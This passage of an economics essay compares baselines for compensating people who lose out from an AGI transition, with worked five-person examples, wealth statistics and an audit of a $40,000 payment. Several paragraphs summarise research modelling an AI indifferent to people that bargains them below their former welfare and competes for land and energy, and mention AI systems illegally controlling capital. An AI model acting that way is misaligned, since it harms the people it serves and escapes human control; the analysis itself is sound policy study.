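In the five-person case, a scheme to repair the harm AGI did to the coal miner owes him nothing, while one to honour his expectation owes him 3, if he was entitled to rely on it. A scheme to win his support might have to offer him 5, to match what he earns today. None of these amounts is mistaken, because the schemes have different purposes.

| Purpose | Baseline that fits | Where people dispute the match |
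|---|---|---|
| Repairing harm | The no-AGI path | Whether every harm calls for repair, and which world without AGI to use |
| Honouring reliance | Legitimate expectations | Whether to pay what the promise was worth or what relying on it cost |
| Winning agreement | What each side gets if talks fail | Whether to reward people for being able to make threats |
| Legitimate rule | Claims to control | Which decisions people have a claim to share in |

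A baker who loses her customers to a better baker is worse off than she would have been without him, but hardly anyone thinks he should pay her. So a counterfactual loss alone doesn't entitle someone to compensation. An AI company could compare itself to the better baker. A translator it displaces could answer that the first baker can improve her bread or open a shop elsewhere, whereas a machine that does all translation leaves translators with neither option. This answer seems good if nearly every trade disappears, but weaker if only translation does.

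People who agree that we should honour reliance can still disagree about how much compensation is due. Suppose a hospital promises a woman a post at $70,000 a year if she completes a training course. She gives up a $50,000 job for a year and pays $20,000 for the course, and the hospital then gives the work to a machine. If she can get her old job back, $70,000 would put her back where she started, because that is what she lost by relying on the promise. Giving her what the hospital promised would take $400,000 over 20 years, because the post would have paid $20,000 a year more than her old job.

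Agreement is a practical aim, and it may require paying people who have no moral claim to compensation. A landlord who can block a power line may get more than a tenant who can't, even though the line spoils both their views. One could instead ask what people would agree to under fairer conditions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt for an AI model to list everyone involved, look for actions that could benefit them all, and simulate how they would negotiate. This might produce a sensible proposal, but its terms would depend on the model's assumptions about what happens to each person if the talks fail, and the real people being simulated would not have agreed to it.

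If the purpose is legitimate rule, income is the wrong thing to compare, because the farmer grew richer but still lost his say over the river. People who think good results can give a government the right to rule would accept a smaller share of control for citizens than people who think that right comes only from those the government affects.

### Four ways to handle disagreement

People who disagree about the purpose of compensation may still have to agree on how much to pay. They could pick one baseline, accept several and pay each person by whichever is highest, guarantee everyone a floor and a share of the gains, or negotiate. The table shows what each approach would cost the shareholder in the five-person case, in thousands of dollars a year. As before, her payments do not reduce the total of 5,515.

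| Approach | Net cost to the shareholder | Who is still below today's income, the no-AGI path or expectations |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline, the no-AGI path | 10 | Translator, miner, founder |
| Highest-claim rule | 635 | Nobody |
| Today's income as a floor, plus a tenth of the gains shared equally | 391 | Founder |
| Negotiation, if the transition goes ahead when talks fail | 0 | Translator, miner, founder |
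| Negotiation, if nobody builds AGI when talks fail | 3,381 | Nobody |

Using one baseline is cheap and clear, but it leaves out anyone whose complaint rests on another. The highest-claim rule pays each person enough to reach the highest baseline valid for them. With the first three baselines, the translator's highest claim is 90, the farmer's 5, the miner's 40, the founder's 1,000 and the shareholder's 700, which add up to 1,835. The farmer and the shareholder already have more than their claims, so the shareholder has to pay only the others' shortfalls, which are 30 for the translator, 5 for the miner and 600 for the founder. The total of 635 is 2 more than it costs to compensate for disappointed expectations alone, and the extra 2 goes to the miner.

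Under this rule, nobody has to decide which baseline is the true one, but everybody has a reason to add baselines to the list. If the founder's hope is left out, her highest claim falls to the 120 she would have earned without AGI, and the payment falls to 35. If an equal claim to the total is added, everyone's highest claim becomes 1,103, and the rule divides the total equally. The list therefore matters much more than the rule, and people should agree on the list before they know the amounts.

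A floor plus a share of the gains needs less evidence about each person. Suppose a scheme guarantees everyone today's income and divides a tenth of the total gain over today equally among all five people. The gain is 4,823, so each of them gets about 96, and the miner also gets the 5 he needs to reach the floor. This puts the translator on 156 and the miner on 136, well above anything they could claim under the first three baselines. The founder has 496, which is 504 below what she expected. Equal payments work well for many small claims, but covering one large claim this way is expensive because everyone must receive the same amount. Bringing the founder up to 1,000 would take 62 percent of the gains.

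### What each side gets if talks fail

In a negotiation, the baseline is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over this point. If they all value an extra dollar equally and can pay one another freely, this rule gives them all the same gain.

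The amount the shareholder pays depends on who can stop the transition. Suppose the other four people can. If talks fail, everyone follows the no-AGI path, and their incomes add up to 920. An agreement adds 4,595, which is split equally, so each person gains 919. The translator gets 989, the farmer 924, the miner 944 and the founder 1,039. The shareholder pays 3,381 and keeps 1,619. Now suppose the shareholder can go ahead without the others. If talks fail, the transition happens anyway and nobody is compensated. Any payment would leave her worse off than that, so under the same method she pays nothing.

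A stronger party could also push the others below the no-AGI path. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes what people had before AI from what they would have if bargaining with an AI failed, and points out that bargaining guarantees them only the second. If AI-run businesses could outbid the translator for housing and energy, her income might buy only what 35 buys now. She would then accept an offer of 40. That agreement would be peaceful and better for her than none, but it would leave her 30 below the no-AGI path.

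The paper's model shows when an AI with no concern for people would still leave them as well off as before. People receive a share x of all resources, and their welfare is:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

Here s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have all the resources and s is 1, so their welfare is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to be equally well off.

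An AI without concern for people would give them no more than their cooperation adds to what it can produce. If it could produce 80 percent of its output without them, it would give up at most 20 percent of the resources, which is more than they need. If it could produce 95 percent without them, it would give up at most 5 percent, and their welfare would be at most 0.39, or 62 percent of its former level. In the model, making the AI more capable doesn't change this limit unless it also makes the AI less dependent on people. Mohseni adds that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it. A company that no longer needed workers would be in much the same position as the AI.

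An AI that needs nothing from people could leave them alone, and failed talks would then do them no harm. Mohseni accepts this but expects an AI with open-ended goals to compete with people for land, energy and materials. The paper assumes that AI will need people less and less, which could be wrong if new tasks for people keep appearing. Even then, many people might have little to bargain with. If several similar groups can supply what the AI needs, they underbid one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A lone chip manufacturer can therefore negotiate by itself, while translators would have to negotiate together.

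### When the total is too small

A total of 5,515 is enough to satisfy the first three baselines in several ways. The next table shows what happens if the transition produces less.

| Total | Equal share | Can everyone reach their highest claim? | Does equal division achieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,515 | 1,103 | Yes, with 3,680 left over | Yes |
| 3,000 | 600 | Yes, with 1,165 left over | No, the founder is 400 short and the shareholder 100 |
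| 1,500 | 300 | No, the total is 335 too small | No, the founder is 700 short and the shareholder 400 |

With 1,500, not every claim can be met in full. Cutting all the claims by the same proportion would give each person about 82 percent of their claim. The miner would then get 33, less than he earns now, while the founder would get 817, eight times what she earns now. Rejecting the founder's hope instead would reduce the claims to 955 and leave enough for everyone else. When there isn't enough to meet every claim, people have to rank them, which the highest-claim rule was supposed to avoid.

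The table contains two different conditions. Everyone can reach their highest claim in some way if the total is at least the sum of the claims. Equal division satisfies everyone only if one share covers the largest claim:

total ÷ number of people ≥ largest claim

total ≥ number of people × largest claim

For equal division to satisfy all five people, the total must be at least five times the largest claim, or 5 × 1,000 = 5,000. If the total starts out equal to the sum of the claims, it has to grow by a factor equal to the largest claim divided by the average claim.

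For a rough real-world estimate, we can treat people's present wealth as their claims. The largest fortune, Elon Musk's, was $902 billion on December 3, 2026, according to TASS's *Musk's wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026). UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) covers 56 markets with about $518 trillion of personal wealth and 3.85 billion adults, or about $134,600 per adult. Musk has 6.7 million times as much, so total wealth would have to grow by that factor, or nearly 23 doublings, before an equal division left him no poorer than he is now. At 3 percent growth a year, this would take about 530 years.

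The multiple is larger if we include people outside UBS's 56 markets. Those markets hold over 92 percent of the world's wealth, and *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the World Inequality Report 2026, counts 5.6 billion adults worldwide. Average wealth per adult worldwide is therefore at most about $100,000, and the multiple is about 9 million.

The estimate also depends heavily on the price of Musk's shares. His fortune was $461.7 billion in December 2025, which is closer to the date of UBS's figures and gives a multiple of 3.4 million. It was above $1 trillion in October 2026 (Burleigh, *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, 2026) but had fallen to $813 billion by November 25 (International Business Times, *10 Richest Men In The World*, 2026). Its recovery to $902 billion over the next eight days added about 660,000 to the multiple.

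These huge numbers come from requiring both that nobody becomes poorer and that everyone ends up equally wealthy. Meeting the first requirement alone takes no growth, as long as the transition doesn't destroy wealth.

### Floors and limits

A compensation scheme can cap the largest claims and set a minimum for the smallest. The US government's fund for victims of the September 11 attacks did both. When it estimated what each person who died would have earned, it generally ignored income above the 98th percentile, then about $231,000 a year. It also set a minimum award, which mattered most to the families of people who had earned little.

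Suppose the shareholder in the five-person case applies the highest-claim rule but pays nobody more than 100, and brings anyone below 40 up to 40. She pays the translator 30, the farmer 20, the miner 5 and the founder 100, a total of 155 instead of 635. The farmer gets nothing under the highest-claim rule alone because he never had or expected much, but with these changes his income doubles.

A limit on claims to present wealth also lowers the growth needed for equal division to satisfy every claim. Wealth has to grow 74-fold if the limit is $10 million, but only 7.4-fold if it is $1 million. About 58 million adults, or 1.5 percent of those in UBS's markets, have more than $1 million, so the $1 million limit would fully protect the wealth of the other 98.5 percent.

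The argument for limiting compensation is that the last billion dollars of a fortune matters much less to its owner than the last thousand dollars of a pension does to a widow. But anyone above the limit will not be compensated for part of their loss. A government may have good reasons to accept that, but it should then say that it has decided not to compensate some people fully, instead of claiming that nobody loses.

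### Auditing $40,000 a year

Suppose a government promises $40,000 a year to every adult who has lost all wage income, and claims that this means nobody will lose. The payment is the same size as Bostrom and colleagues' basic income, but it goes to far fewer people.

The median full-time employee in the United States earned $1,232 a week in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). That is about $64,100 a year, so someone who lost a job at that wage and got the payment would be about $24,100 a year worse off than now.

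LISEP's *True Weekly Earnings* includes part-time workers and people looking for work as well as full-time employees. For the third quarter of 2025, it puts the median at $1,009 a week and the 25th percentile at $617. The payment is worth $769 a week. If earnings rise evenly between the 25th percentile and the median, about 35 percent of the workforce earns less than the payment and would gain from the exchange, and about 65 percent would lose.

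For the whole world, income per adult has to substitute for earnings. *Global Economic Inequality* puts the average in the poorer half of the world's adults at about $5,100 a year. It reports that the top tenth receive 53 percent of all income and average $159,300 each. These figures imply an average of about $29,000 for the 40 percent in between. The median adult is at the bottom of that middle group, so the median must be below $29,000 and the payment must be well above it. The chapter gives some amounts in euros and others in dollars, but the median would be below $40,000 even if all of them were in euros.

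The table compares the payment with three baselines. On the assumed no-AGI path, American pay grows by 1 percent a year after inflation for ten years, and incomes in the poorer half of the world keep growing by 1.8 percent a year, their average since 1980.

| Baseline | American on median full-time pay | Average adult in the world's poorer half |
|---|---|---|
| Present income | $64,100, loses $24,100 | $5,100, gains $34,900 |
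| No-AGI path after ten years | $70,800, loses $30,800 | $6,100, gains $33,900 |
| Equal claim to output, in a world where $40,000 for everyone costs 5 percent | $800,000, loses $760,000 | $800,000, loses $760,000 |

The 1 percent is a guess. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that median pay rose by 1.5 percent over the past year while prices rose by 3.5 percent, so the pay buys about 1.9 percent less. If that continued for ten years, the American would earn $52,700 without AGI, and her loss would shrink to $12,700. Expectations aren't in the table because they depend on what someone promised her. If her contract guaranteed a rise to $80,000, the payment would leave her $40,000 short.

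The condition that people must have lost all their wages also causes problems. In the five-person case, the translator and the miner still have jobs, so they would get nothing. The miner earns 35 and could gain 5 by quitting. A graduate who has never had a job has no wages to lose. Neither does a subsistence farmer, so many people in the poorer half of the world would not get the $34,900 gain. A single mother of three who qualified would get the same amount as a man who lives alone.

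Some adjustments favour the payment. The American earnings figures are before tax, so an untaxed $40,000 would close part of the gap. People who no longer work also save the cost of commuting and gain about 40 hours a week. But many Americans get health insurance through their jobs, and replacing it could easily cost them more than they save.

If all 122.2 million full-time employees in the United States lost their wages, the payment would cost $4.9 trillion a year. Paying it to all 5.6 billion adults in the world would cost $224 trillion a year, about 1.8 times this year's world output at market exchange rates. The payment would make most of the world's employees richer than they are now, but the government's claim that nobody loses would still be false, because the median American employee would lose.

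### Signs of a bad choice

A baseline chosen only after the results are known is a warning sign. A minister who already knows the five incomes can see that comparing them with today's produces one loser and a bill of 5, and may then claim to have chosen today's incomes on principle. The date can also be chosen to suit the result, as when the port measured the dockers' losses from the year after it had cut their overtime. Publishing the baseline and the date in advance prevents this, provided the announcement doesn't give people time to inflate their claims.

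Using different baselines for different groups is just as suspicious. If we compare the translator with today's income, the miner with the no-AGI path and the founder with her expectations, the translator and the miner are each 10 ahead and the founder is 600 behind. The founder, who is the richest of the three, is then the only loser and would receive all the compensation. Under the highest-claim rule, people may also be judged by different baselines, but everyone has the same list to choose from and can use the baseline that gives them the largest claim.

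An average can rise even if most people lose. UBS reports that the world's personal wealth grew by 10.8 percent in 2025, helped by a weak dollar, while the wealth of the median adult fell in most of the markets it covers. In the United States, average wealth per adult is $696,277 and median wealth is $68,998. Medians are a better test than averages, but they can also rise while some people lose. In the five-person case, the transition raises average income from 138 to 1,103 and median income from 50 to 60, but the miner becomes poorer. Finding losers like him requires following each person from one date to the other.

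Finally, someone may promise payments without funding them. A plan to pay for the $40,000 with a tax on wages would fail just when people needed the money, because the wages would be gone. Revenue from a tax on AI services might not last either. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario for transformative AI in which, if governments do nothing, the share of income that goes to human work tends towards zero, and eventually the share that goes to AI services does too. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of physical capital, such as machines and data centres. Later, AI systems might control some of that capital themselves, perhaps illegally, and a tax office could find it difficult to collect from them.

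A sincere promise can also stop binding once the balance of power changes. Mohseni models people who can halt the transition now but not later. Suppose they get 100 a year if they halt it. Continuing would produce enough to give them 150, but they expect the other side to offer only 60 once it is strong enough to do so. They therefore halt the transition, and both sides lose what they could have gained. A promise of 150 that the stronger party couldn't break would solve the problem, and people are most likely to get one while they can still halt the transition. A public wealth fund that already owns shares in an AI company is therefore better security than the company's pledge to hand some over after it wins, though the fund still needs a court that the company will obey.
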